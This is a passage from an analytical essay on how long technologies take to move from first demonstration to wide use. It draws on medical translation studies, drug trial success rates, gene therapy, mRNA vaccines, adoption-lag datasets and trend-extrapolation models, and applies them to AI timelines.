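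A roadmap can correctly predict when the next generation of chips will arrive but be wrong about which method will produce it. Suppose five methods could each deliver that generation, and each has a 40% chance of being ready on time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is ready is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. If a forecast relies on one method's first demonstration to predict that the method will be ready on time, it has a 40% chance of being right. When EUV was late, manufacturers kept shrinking chips with deep-ultraviolet lithography.

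But the shared schedule could not overcome every physical limit. Roadmaps from the early 2000s projected that processors would run at more than 10 gigahertz by 2010, but most ran at about 3. Engineers had kept heat under control by lowering the voltage as transistors shrank. By about 2005 they could lower it only slightly more, because too much current would leak through transistors that were switched off.

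A schedule also fails when nobody will pay for the work. In May 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC (2008) announced that they aimed to start moving from 300-millimetre to 450-millimetre wafers in 2012. The larger wafers have 2.25 times the area, so each could carry more than twice as many chips. But equipment makers would have had to redesign their machines. According to *450mm by 2012* (Montgomery, 2008), they had paid much of the cost of the previous change in wafer size and earned far less from it than they had hoped.

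By January 2014 the target for volume manufacture on 450-millimetre wafers had slipped to 2018 or 2019. Intel, the main backer, pulled back that year because its existing factories had spare capacity, and TSMC withdrew two years later. The companies' joint research programme closed at the end of 2016. In McGrath's *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon* (2017), the analyst Dan Hutcheson called the 450-millimetre wafer "probably dead for another five to 10 years". Nearly ten years later, the largest wafers in commercial production are still 300 millimetres across.

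## Promising results that never arrive: medicine

Researchers can calculate a failure rate from medicine's records, but not from the Computer History Museum's list of forgotten memory technologies. Journals publish promising laboratory results and regulators license treatments, so a researcher can take a batch of old papers and look up what became of every claim.

### The 101 promises

In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003) screened papers published between 1979 and 1983 in six leading journals, including *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*. They found 101 that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease, and checked how far each technology had got by October 2002.

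| Stage reached | Number | Share of all 101 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising paper | 101 | 100% | |
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% | 27% |
| At least one positive randomised trial | 19 | 19% | 70% |
| Licence for clinical use | 5 | 5% | 26% |
| Extensive use | 1 | 1% | 20% |

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison, and a positive trial is one that favours the treatment. The last column gives the share of technologies from the previous stage that reached each stage. About three-quarters of the promising technologies never reached a randomised trial. Those that did usually had at least one positive result, but only about a quarter of those with a positive result were later licensed.

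Positive results are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because trials are often small. In *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (2006), Ioannidis put the typical randomised trial at only 80 patients. Suppose one treatment works for every ten that don't, and a small trial gives a positive result for 20% of working treatments and 5% of useless ones. A positive result then multiplies the odds that a treatment works by 4, from 1 to 10 up to 4 to 10, which is still less than a 30% chance.

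Reading the table from the bottom up produces survivorship bias. A historian who studies the one widely used treatment will find a promising paper, a randomised trial, a positive result and a licence, in that order. But only 1% of the promising papers led to a widely used treatment. Forecasters need that figure, and they can't calculate it from histories of successful technologies alone.

The 1% rests on one success among 101, so the true rate of extensive use could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. The true rate of licensing could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. Some technologies may also have succeeded after 2002, although those without a published human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to get one later. The 1% shouldn't be applied to demonstrations of working products, such as an aeroplane or transistor, because it comes from laboratory findings, which are at a much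 earlier stage.

A company's involvement was the best predictor of a human trial. Technologies moved to trials about eight times as fast when one of the paper's authors worked in industry, with a margin of error from three to nineteen times. Companies may have pushed their own projects harder or picked better ones, and the study can't separate the two. Either way, a company's commitment helped predict which technologies would reach trials, much as airline orders were a better guide to the Boeing 747's future than its first flight. *Materializing research promises* (Ioannidis, 2004) raised another possibility, that much basic science had claimed too much too soon.

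*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) followed a newer and larger sample of 281 treatments whose first animal study was at least ten years old. Half had reached a human study and 40% a randomised trial, far more than in the 1979–1983 papers, but again few (5%) had been approved. The sample leans heavily towards diseases of the nervous system, which are hard to treat.

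The strength of animal results had little influence on which treatments were tested in people. Ioannidis cites a review of 1,026 experimental stroke treatments in which those later tested in people had reduced brain damage in animals by about as much as the rest.

### Seventeen years and twenty-four years

People in health policy often say that research takes 17 years to reach patients. In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) reviewed 23 papers on this delay and found that few measured the same thing.

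| Subject | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Various treatments | original research | use in practice | 17 |
| Care of newborn babies | earliest of four generations of papers | most recent paper | 13 to 21, typically 17 |
| Drugs | discovery | sale | 10 to 17 |
| US drugs | first human testing | approval | 7.5 |
| Electrocardiogram | first relevant publication | clinical advance | 306 |

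The number 17 appears three times, for three different intervals. In the first row it is the sum of averages from separate studies of separate stages. One stage took 6 to 13 years, and allowing for that range gives a total of 17 to 23. In the third row 17 is the upper limit. Morris and colleagues suggest that the estimates may agree partly because citation indexes and people's memories go back only so far, which limits the lag that researchers can measure.

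A short lag isn't always good. Doctors widely gave lidocaine to prevent dangerous heart rhythms after heart attacks for 25 years with no evidence that it worked. Morris and colleagues argue that some delay is needed to find out whether a treatment is safe and effective, but that nobody has worked out how much.

The other well-known figure comes from *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (2008). Contopoulos-Ioannidis and three colleagues took 32 treatments claimed to be effective in papers published between 1990 and 2004 with at least 1,000 citations each, and traced each treatment back to the first paper or patent on the substance. The median lag was 24 years, according to the cancer surgeon David Gorski on Science-Based Medicine, and the middle half of the lags ran from 14 to 44 years.

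Not all of these 32 famous treatments were successes. Later studies contradicted some of the claims or found smaller benefits, and for those the median was 44 years, compared with 17 for claims that held up. Vitamin E, for example, had been available for decades before researchers claimed that it prevented heart disease. Choosing by citations also left out important successes. *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a blog post about the study, notes that bone marrow transplants and the antibodies used against cancer did not make the list.

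A lag measured only on treatments that won approval is easy to misuse. Ineichen and colleagues found a median of ten years from first animal study to approval among the few treatments that were approved. They could not calculate a median for all treatments, because most were never approved. If 5% of treatments win approval, and half of those do so within ten years, a treatment's chance of approval within ten years is 2.5%, one-twentieth of the 50% that a reader might infer from the median.

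### Where the years go

A new drug normally passes through three phases of human trials and then a regulator's review. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) reports how often nearly 11,000 development programmes moved on from each stage between 2014 and 2023.

| Stage | Main question | Share that moved on |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 47.3% |
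| Phase II | Does it seem to work in patients? | 28.0% |
| Phase III | Does it work in a large group, compared with a placebo or existing treatment? | 55.0% |
| Review | Do the benefits justify approval? | 91.8% |

Multiplying the four rates gives a 6.7% chance that a drug entering Phase I will reach the market. Even a drug that has passed Phase II, and so appears to work in patients, has only about a 50% chance of reaching the market. The overall rate was 10.4% in an analysis published in 2014. Part of the fall is deliberate, because companies now use Phase I to look for early signs of benefit and drop weak candidates before the expensive trials. But the later phases have also become harder to pass.

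These rates depend on how analysts handle missing records. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) reports 6.9% from multiplying phase rates and 13.8% from tracing each programme from start to finish in the same data. The second method filled in phases that many programmes must have passed but had no record of. Success rates vary even more by type of treatment. By the second method, 33.4% of vaccines for infectious diseases succeeded, compared with 3.4% of cancer drugs.

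Most failures in drug trials come from the treatment itself. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) found in *Need for NAMs* that 80% to 91% of drugs entering trials failed in every period since the 1960s, and that 77% of failures were due to safety, effectiveness or how the body handles the drug. Several of the researchers work for organisations that oppose animal testing, and they argue against it in the paper, but their failure rates agree with the industry's own.

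Showing that a treatment is safe takes time, partly because trials need many patients to rule out rare harms. If none of n patients in a trial suffers a particular harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n. Ruling out a harm that affects one patient in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 patients. Some harms also appear years after treatment, and adding patients does not reveal them sooner.

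Clinical trials are the smaller part of the wait for a new drug. In *Timelines of translational science*, McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017) studied drugs that US regulators approved from 2010 to 2014. The median drug spent 8 years in trials, but its approval came 36 years after research on its target, the molecule it acts on, began growing rapidly. They dated that growth from the number of papers published on each target, which typically grows exponentially and then slows. No drug was approved before this slowdown, and drugs that entered trials before it spent an average of three years longer in them. The sample includes only approved drugs, so it can't show how many early attempts failed, and the researchers warn that it doesn't prove that immature research causes failure.

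### Gene therapy and CRISPR

Gene therapy aims to treat a disease by giving patients a working copy of a faulty gene. After an unsuccessful attempt in the 1970s, US researchers began the first approved trial of a therapeutic gene in 1990. They took white blood cells from two children with ADA-SCID, an inherited disease that severely weakens the immune system, added the missing gene and returned the cells. The children did well but kept taking a replacement enzyme, so their doctors couldn't tell how much the gene had helped.

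The delivery method held the field back. Researchers used modified viruses to carry genes into cells. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer with a mild liver disease, died four days after an infusion because his immune system reacted violently to the virus. *CRISPR Gene Therapy*, a review, notes that two monkeys had developed similar fatal liver damage in earlier tests. Then 5 of 20 children treated for another form of SCID developed leukaemia, because the virus had inserted its gene next to one that can cause cancer. The leukaemia appeared two to six years after treatment, according to *Gene Therapy for Retinal Degenerative Diseases*, so a short trial would have counted these children as successes.

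China licensed a gene therapy for cancer in 2003, and Europe licensed its first, Glybera, in 2012. Glybera treated a very rare disease and cost about €1 million. Only one patient received it commercially before its maker withdrew it in 2017. Europe approved a gene therapy for ADA-SCID itself in 2016, 26 years after the first trial. *Navigating disruption in the PID landscape* (2025) still describes a bone marrow transplant as the standard treatment for severe immune disorders of this kind.

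CRISPR, a method of cutting DNA at a chosen place, moved faster. Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed in 2012 that they could program it to cut DNA in a test tube. In November 2023 Britain approved Casgevy, a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease and a related blood disorder, and the United States followed in December. The first approval came 11 years after the test-tube result and 36 years after researchers first noticed the odd DNA repeats behind the method, in 1987.

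Casgevy's developers avoided several of gene therapy's old problems. They edit a patient's blood stem cells outside the body, so no virus has to carry a gene into the patient. Doctors return the cells much as they would in a bone marrow transplant, which they already knew how to do. Researchers also understood the target well. Some people with sickle cell disease naturally keep making fetal haemoglobin and have milder symptoms, and in 2008 researchers identified a gene that switches off its production. The rest of the plan was nearly complete when CRISPR provided the missing tool.

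Use has grown more slowly than approvals. US regulators extended Casgevy's approval to children as young as two in July 2026, its maker Vertex (2026) announced. The Biotech Times' *CRISPR Therapeutics posts $99m CASGEVY quarter as pipeline advances* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue nearly six times that of a year earlier. At the US list price of $2.2 million, $99 million would pay for about 45 patients, and roughly 100,000 Americans have sickle cell disease. Each patient needs chemotherapy and a personal batch of edited cells, which can take up to six months to make and test.

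### mRNA vaccines

An mRNA vaccine gives cells temporary instructions to make a piece of a virus, which trains the immune system to recognise the virus. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 are the usual example of a promising result reaching patients with almost no delay.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Researchers inject mRNA into mice, whose muscles make the protein it encodes |
| 2005 | Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman alter mRNA so that it provokes less inflammation |
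| 2017 | Researchers studying MERS, a related coronavirus, publish a way to hold its spike protein in the shape a vaccine needs |
| 2018 | US regulators approve the first drug that uses tiny fat particles to carry RNA into cells |
| January 11, 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the new virus's genetic sequence |
| March 16, 2020 | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
| July 27, 2020 | Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech begin their large final trials |
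| December 2, 2020 | Britain authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine |

The lag to a COVID-19 mRNA vaccine was under 11 months counting from the virus's genetic sequence and 30 years counting from the 1990 mouse experiment. In 1990 nobody could have known that the remaining work included calming the immune response to the mRNA, protecting it on its way into cells and stabilising the spike protein. By January 2020 researchers had dealt with all three.

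The remaining work was mostly testing and manufacturing, and money could speed up both. Hanney, Wooding and colleagues (2020), in *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, written while vaccines were still being developed, listed four ways to shorten a lag: spend more, do stages in parallel, start a stage before the previous one has succeeded, and streamline procedures. Companies normally avoid the third because it is expensive. If a Phase III trial costs $100 million and a company starts it before seeing the Phase II results, a 72% failure rate in Phase II means an expected loss of $72 million. In 2020, getting a vaccine sooner was worth far more than that, and governments took on much of the risk, even paying for doses that might have had to be thrown away.

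The pandemic also shortened the trials. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people and waited for enough of them to fall ill. By November, 170 had fallen ill, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, which gives an effectiveness of 1 − 8/162, or 95%. If infections had been a tenth as common, the same trial would have needed about ten times as long to collect as many cases.

A head start did not guarantee success. Hanney and colleagues described two teams that had already worked on MERS vaccines. Sarah Gilbert's team at Oxford aimed to have a vaccine ready in autumn 2020 and received British authorisation on December 30. The American company Inovio reported promising results in animals but dropped its vaccine in 2022. The German company CureVac had long experience with mRNA but did not use Karikó and Weissman's alteration. Its vaccine was only about 48% effective, though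 new variants may have lowered that figure, and CureVac withdrew it in 2021.

In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Governments have since spent billions of dollars, and there is still no licensed vaccine. Researchers developing COVID-19 vaccines knew that the immune system could defeat the virus, because most people recover. The immune system almost never clears HIV on its own, and HIV changes so fast that researchers still don't know how to train the immune system to stop it. Emergency spending can remove the wait for funding, factories and paperwork, but it can't ensure that researchers make a necessary discovery by a given date.

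AI may shorten the search for new drugs, but the first evidence is mixed. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that 75% of AI-enabled drug programmes at small companies passed Phase I over the latest three years, well above the rate for comparable programmes without AI. The AI-enabled programmes did no better in Phase II, and too few had completed Phase III to compare. If 75% of all drugs passed Phase I and Chancellor's other rates stayed the same, the chance of reaching the market would rise from 6.7% to 10.6%. The sample is small, and the gain has not yet appeared in the industry as a whole. Trials took longer overall in 2025, and the gaps between them grew by three months (IQVIA Institute, *Global R&D Trends 2026*, 2026).

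## How long the lag has been across many technologies

Medical researchers can count failures, but records of other technologies mostly cover the ones that succeeded. Several groups have used such records to measure the lag for dozens of technologies, from steam engines to mobile phone networks. Their estimates of the typical lag range from 10 to 45 years, largely because they chose different start and end points.

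### From a prototype to a fifth of peak use

Gross, Hanna and colleagues, in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (2018), timed the development and spread of 13 technologies, including cars, cash machines, flat-screen televisions and solar panels. They generally counted from the first laboratory test of a prototype. They stopped when the number in use (or generating capacity, for power stations) reached 20% of its peak, usually in one country that adopted the technology early. The 20% threshold is a judgement, since earlier researchers had used anything from 1% to 50%.

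| Group | Prototype to first sale (median years) | First sale to 20% of peak (median years) | Whole lag (median years) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of product (4) | 21 | 16.5 | 35.5 | 22–69 |
| Replacements for existing products (5) | 10 | 15 | 27 | 20–32 |
| Electricity generation (4) | 24 | 19 | 43 | 39–55 |
| All 13 | 18 | 18 | 32 | 20–69 |

The nine products that people or firms buy to use (the first two groups) had a median lag of 27 years. Power stations took longer, probably because they last for decades, so owners seldom need new ones, and engineers need time to learn to build large units. Law can add to the delay. Modern gas-fired plants took 46 years to become widespread in Britain, but a European restriction on burning gas for electricity covered 15 of those years. Once British companies could build them, the plants reached the 20% mark in five years.

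The sample contains only successful technologies, as the researchers acknowledge, and one of them was counted too early. The study lists LED light bulbs as taking 24 years, but in 2016 they made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes, below the threshold. Leaving them out raises the median from 32 years to about 36.

Cars had the longest lag, at 69 years, which surprised the researchers. A German-built vehicle with a combustion engine ran in 1885, and Americans owned 53 million household vehicles in 1954, 20% of the 258 million they owned in 2014. Americans were driving in large numbers long before 1954, but the total kept growing for another sixty years as the population and incomes rose, which pushed the 20% mark later.

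### Arrival in a country

Economists have built much larger datasets by recording when each technology reached each country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) found that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found an average of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, added recent energy and mobile technologies, for a total of 31, and found an average of 41 years. The three averages are close, but the studies are not independent because they share a method and much of their data.

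The records often begin after a technology has arrived, so the economists infer the date from the shape of the growth that follows. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's use depends partly on

ln(years since invention − adoption lag)

The quantity in brackets is the number of years since the technology arrived. Its logarithm rises by 0.69 between the first year and the second, but by only 0.02 between the fiftieth and the fifty-first. If telephone use in a country is growing fast but the growth is slowing sharply, the telephone probably arrived recently. If growth has settled to a steady rate, the telephone arrived long ago. The model also allows for the country's income and for steady improvement in the technology.

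Individual estimates are rough. Fink and colleagues kept only the 57% that were plausible and statistically precise, and a few of those still date a country's adoption of a technology up to nine years before its invention. Among the estimates they kept, the median lag was 36 years, but a tenth were 7 years or less and a tenth were 81 or more.

These averages include countries that waited a very long time, so they don't describe the lag in the country where a technology began. A technology can also arrive in a country without being widely used. Comin and Mestieri measured how intensively each country used a technology after it arrived, and outside the West the average was 47% of the Western level. Over two centuries, the gap in arrival times between rich and poor countries narrowed, while the gap in intensity widened. When they put both trends into a model of economic growth, the income gap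 between Western and other countries grew 2.9-fold from 1820 to 2000, compared with an actual increase of 3.9-fold. The widening gap in intensity accounted for the divergence in the twentieth century. A technology can therefore be present in almost every country for decades before it has much effect on many of their economies.

### The early years on the market

Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, timed an earlier part of the process, from the first sale that led to regular production until 2.5% of potential users had adopted the technology. This took an average of 22 years, with a range of 4 to 85, across 16 energy technologies, a category in which they included bicycles and mobile phones.

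The lag can also be measured between other events, such as the first prototype and the year of the largest fall in cost. Using the earliest start and the latest finish for each technology raised the average lag from 22 years to 75. Stationary steam engines left their early phase in 1727 by one measure and in 1880 by another.

Several technologies appear in more than one dataset, so the effect of the clock is easy to see. The figures below are in years.

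| Technology | Gross and colleagues: prototype to 20% of peak use | Bento and Wilson: first regular sales to 2.5% of potential users | Fink and colleagues: invention to arrival in the average country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 69 | 23 | 39 |
| Wind power | 40 | 15 | 23 |
| Nuclear power | 39 | 13 | not included |
| Mobile phones | 29 | 14 | 14 |
| Solar power | 55 | not included | 56 |

Some of the remaining differences come from the choice of invention date. Fink and colleagues date wind power from a large Danish turbine of 1978, while Gross's team dates it from 1957. Starting from 1957 would lengthen Fink and colleagues' lag from 23 years to 44.

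Such choices have led to a long argument among energy researchers. Benjamin Sovacool argued in 2016 that energy transitions can be quick, citing examples such as French nuclear power and improved stoves in rural China. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet replied in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* (2016) that these transitions seemed quicker than others because researchers had defined and measured them differently. French nuclear power can support either side, because it took 21 years to reach wide use from the first commercial reactor, but 39 from the first work on the technology.

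Technologies spread faster when they fit what already exists. Danish wind turbines could feed an existing electricity grid, while steam engines needed new kinds of machine, transport and business. Bento and Wilson found shorter early phases for technologies that could readily replace existing ones, although they sorted the technologies by their own judgement. The first table also shows shorter lags for replacement products.

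*Formative Phase Lengths for a Sample of Energy Technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2014) found almost no correlation between the length of a technology's early phase and the time it later took to spread. Refinery equipment, jet aircraft and nuclear power all got through the early phase quickly, in 4, 7 and 13 years respectively, but wartime demand had sped up all three.

### Four technologies on one clock

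The most recent comparison, *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), lines up electricity, personal computers, the internet and AI by the date of each one's first usable product. Esposito and Zhang both work at micro1, an AI company.

| Technology | Breakthrough | First usable product | Mass standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Edison's lamp and first power station, 1879–82 | Niagara transmission line, 1896 | none given |
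| Personal computers | microprocessor, 1971 | Apple II and two rivals, 1977 | IBM PC, 1981 |
| Internet | none given | commercial internet, 1995 | none given |
| AI | AlexNet, 2012 | GPT-2, 2019 | ChatGPT, 2022 |

The wait from breakthrough to product fell from 14 years for electricity to 6 for computers and 6 for AI. The wait from product to mass standard was about four years both times.

The shortening depends on a few debatable dates. Edison's Pearl Street station was already selling electricity to customers in New York in 1882, so a historian could reasonably call it the first usable product, which would make the wait zero. GPT-2 was hardly a product, and OpenAI at first released only a small version of it. If ChatGPT was the first usable AI product, the wait was ten years. With both changes, the waits lengthen from 0 to 6 to 10 years.

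Counting from the first usable product makes it easier to compare how many people used each technology. Seven years after the first mass-market personal computers, 25% of employed Americans used a computer at work, and it took 16 years to reach 46%. The internet reached 42% in six years. By Esposito and Zhang's count, AI use at work is now about as common as internet use was at the same age. But these figures include anyone who uses the technology at all, and heavy use can come much later. Eight years after the Niagara line opened, electric motors supplied only a tenth of the power in American factories.

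### Are lags getting shorter?

Most of the country data suggest that adoption lags are getting shorter. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted newer technologies faster. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' levels of use had converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. According to Fink and colleagues, the adoption lag is about 1.1% shorter for each year later a technology was invented, which compounds to a 67% reduction over a century.

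Much of this is poorer countries catching up. In advanced economies, the lag shrank by only about 0.7% for each year later that a technology was invented, which halves it over a century. In developing economies, it shrank by about 1.2%. If both trends continued, a technology invented in 2026 would take nearly 10 years to arrive in a typical advanced economy and under 8 in a typical developing one. Poorer countries probably won't routinely get new technologies first, so at least one of the trends is unlikely to continue.

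The evidence of a recent speed-up is weaker still. Fink and colleagues found that lags for technologies invented after 1990 shrank by 5.7% with each later year of invention, but their data include only three such technologies, all successive generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G). They date these networks from commercial launch, but solar panels and electric cars from a laboratory cell and a prototype. Operators could also reuse much of the previous network. And the researchers count everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they use it.

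Bento and Wilson found no clear acceleration in the early years of their 16 technologies. They also cite some studies that found consumer goods took off sooner after the Second World War, and others that found no change in how long products took to reach the market or to spread.

Even if lags had stayed the same, recent technologies would appear to have shorter ones, because the slow ones haven't spread yet and so are missing from the data. Suppose lags have always been distributed evenly between 20 and 70 years, an average of 45. By 2026, every successful invention from 1900 has had time to spread. An invention from 1990 has had only 36 years, so a researcher can see only the lags between 20 and 36 years, which average 28. The average lag would therefore appear 17 years shorter for inventions from 1990 than for those from 1900.

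Technologies whose use is still growing add another error, because Gross and colleagues treat the latest level of use as the peak when they don't yet know the true one. Suppose use follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve and takes 30 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its peak. A researcher who measures it halfway up will mistake that level for the peak and mark wide use at 10% of the true peak instead of 20%. This makes the lag look about five and a half years too short. The researchers point out this bias and want a larger sample before concluding that recent products spread faster.

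The wait before a demonstration, from when an invention becomes possible to when someone builds it, does seem to have shortened. In 2026 Brian Potter, who writes about the history of industry and construction, used Claude to estimate how early people could have built each of 166 inventions, and found that the gap between the possible date and the actual one shrank after 1900. These estimates are a language model's judgements, and no record exists to check them against. The lag after a demonstration could even grow if inventors now act on an idea almost as soon as it becomes feasible, because the supporting technologies would have had less time to develop.

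### A demonstration made in 2026

The table applies each dataset's lag to a demonstration made in 2026, assuming that the technology eventually succeeds. It includes a study by Agarwal and Bayus, cited by Bento and Wilson, in which 30 American products took an average of 30 years to go from invention to market and another 14 years before sales took off.

| Dataset | Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical lag in years (range) | Date for a 2026 start (range) |
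|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esposito and Zhang, computers and AI | breakthrough | mass standard | 10 | 2036 |
| Bento and Wilson, 16 technologies | first regular sales | 2.5% of potential users | 22 (4–85) | 2048 (2030–2111) |
| Gross and colleagues, 13 technologies | prototype | 20% of peak use | 32 (20–69) | 2058 (2046–2095) |
| Fink and colleagues, 31 technologies | invention | arrival in the average country | 41 (7–81, leaving out the top and bottom tenths) | 2067 (2033–2107) |
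| Comin and Mestieri, 25 technologies | invention | arrival in the average country | 42 | 2068 |
| Agarwal and Bayus, 30 products | invention | sales take off | 44 | 2070 |
| Comin and Hobijn, 15 technologies | invention | arrival in the average country | 45 | 2071 |

The typical dates span 35 years, and the ranges run from 2030 to 2111. The second row's dates are too early for most demonstrations, because that row counts the lag only from the start of sales. Adding the 18-year median that Gross and colleagues found between prototype and first sale would move its typical date from 2048 to about 2066.

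Short timelines require a much faster path than almost any of these technologies took. None of the 13 in the Gross dataset went from prototype to wide use in under 20 years. With a sample this small, the true share that would do so within five years could still be as high as about 21%, though that limit is generous because the sample includes only successes. These lags already include time spent on unforeseen hurdles. Given eventual success, they therefore correspond to the whole formula in the first section, and multiplying by q again would count those hurdles twice.

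Sarma and colleagues' caution about comparing AI with electricity applies here too, because most of these technologies are physical objects and none could help deploy itself. A narrower comparison might therefore be fairer. Fink and colleagues found that differences between technologies alone explain 58% of the variation in lags, about twice as much as differences between countries, so the choice of comparison matters.

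It isn't obvious which past technologies AI should be compared with. An AI model that answers customers' questions in place of an older program resembles a replacement product, and those took 20 to 32 years from prototype to wide use. Transformative AI would have to reorganise much of the economy, as steam and electricity did. In *Big tech transitions are slow* (Roots of Progress, 2024), Jason Crawford writes that Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, but that steam took more than fifty years to become common in factories and about a hundred to move ships and trains. Railways at first increased the number of horses, because goods still had to be carried to and from stations. Steam engines never became light enough for most farm work, so horses pulled ploughs until petrol tractors replaced them. Crawford thinks each great transition has been faster than the last,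 but he still expects the transition to AI to take decades.

The starting date is just as uncertain. Counting from a 2026 demonstration treats it as the prototype, but the model behind the Riemann proof belongs to a line of systems that companies had been selling for years. Adding the 32-year median gives 2044 if the count starts at AlexNet, 2051 at GPT-2, 2054 at ChatGPT and 2058 at a 2026 demonstration. If forecasters restart the count at each impressive result, the predicted arrival will be 32 years away every time.

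## Forecasting from a measured trend instead of one event

Trend extrapolation doesn't need an event to start the clock, because it works from a quantity that people have measured many times.

The first commercial nuclear power plant opened in 1956, and solar panels had their first practical use in 1958, on a satellite. A forecaster relying on those two events would have predicted much the same future for both, but their prices moved in opposite directions. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that, after inflation, the price of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, while the cost of American nuclear electricity roughly doubled or tripled. Nuclear power still spread first, because solar panels started out so expensive. To turn solar's price trend into a date, a forecaster also needs a target, such as the price at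 which solar power can compete with coal.

### Extending the trend for 53 technologies

In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested six proposed laws of progress on the cost records of 62 technologies. They used hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at a past date and comparing the forecast with what happened. The six laws included a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year, and Wright's law, from 1936, in which cost falls by the same percentage each time total production to date doubles.

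Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law came close, according to the summary quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and when one law was too optimistic, the other usually was too. The small difference is convenient for forecasters because Moore's law needs only dates, while Wright's law also needs a forecast of production.

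Farmer and Lafond then worked out how wrong a Moore's law forecast is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + noise

In a random walk with drift, the drift μ is the average yearly change and K is the standard deviation of the random yearly shocks. A straight line fitted through the data treats a lucky year as a temporary departure from the line, whereas in a random walk the next year's progress starts from the new level. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

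The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ times the estimated drift. It can go wrong in two ways. Future shocks accumulate, and because they are independent their variances add up to K²τ. The estimated drift is also uncertain. Averaging m past changes gives it a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies that mistake by τ, which adds K²τ²/m. So

variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

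The forecast error comes from random future changes and from uncertainty about the drift, which is the average rate of change. The two contribute equally when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back, and uncertainty about the drift contributes more in longer forecasts. A single event provides no past changes from which to estimate the drift, so the error has no limit.

The record for transistor prices, for example, has 37 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24. Ten years ahead, the model forecasts a fall of 5 in the logarithm of the price, or about 148-fold. The variance is 0.24² × (10 + 10²/37) = 0.73, so the typical error is 0.86 in the logarithm, or a factor of 2.4 in price. At a drift of 0.50 a year, that error equals 1.7 years of progress. The table shows the same calculation for three other technologies.

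| Technology | Yearly changes (m) | Drift (μ) | Noise (K) | Forecast fall over ten years | Typical error in price | Error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 19 | −0.58 | 0.32 | 330-fold | factor of 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Transistors | 37 | −0.50 | 0.24 | 148-fold | factor of 2.4 | 1.7 |
| DRAM | 36 | −0.45 | 0.38 | 90-fold | factor of 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Aluminium | 39 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 1.2-fold | factor of 1.3 | 14 |

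The aluminium forecast has the smallest error in price and by far the largest in time. Extending a trend gives a useful date only when the quantity changes quickly relative to its noise. The error estimates are also slightly too small, because good years tend to follow good years. Allowing for that widens the error for transistors by about 15%.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method with 6,391 hindcasts reaching up to twenty years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. Once they scaled the errors by each technology's noise, the errors for technologies as different as chemicals and computer memory followed the same distribution. They concluded that trends do break, but not often enough to ruin the forecasts. By contrast, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

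The test was easier than a real forecast because the researchers dropped 13 of their 66 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the start of the record could not have known which ones to drop. The method also does not show when a trend is about to stop, as the growth in fusion's triple product did in the 1990s.

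### How much one result should change

In this model, a surprising result is the newest point in the series. If it is J above the forecast in logarithms, the starting level rises by J, and the drift, which is an average over m changes, rises by J/m. The forecast for τ years ahead therefore rises by J × (1 + τ/m). If a result matches the forecast, the forecasts for later years stay the same, even if the result becomes famous.

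Suppose a measure of AI ability has doubled every seven months for seven years, and the trend reaches a target in two years. A new model that scores twice what the trend predicts makes the forecast date about nine months earlier (7 × (1 + 2/7)). People who conclude from such a model that the last obstacle has been overcome usually move their forecasts by much more.

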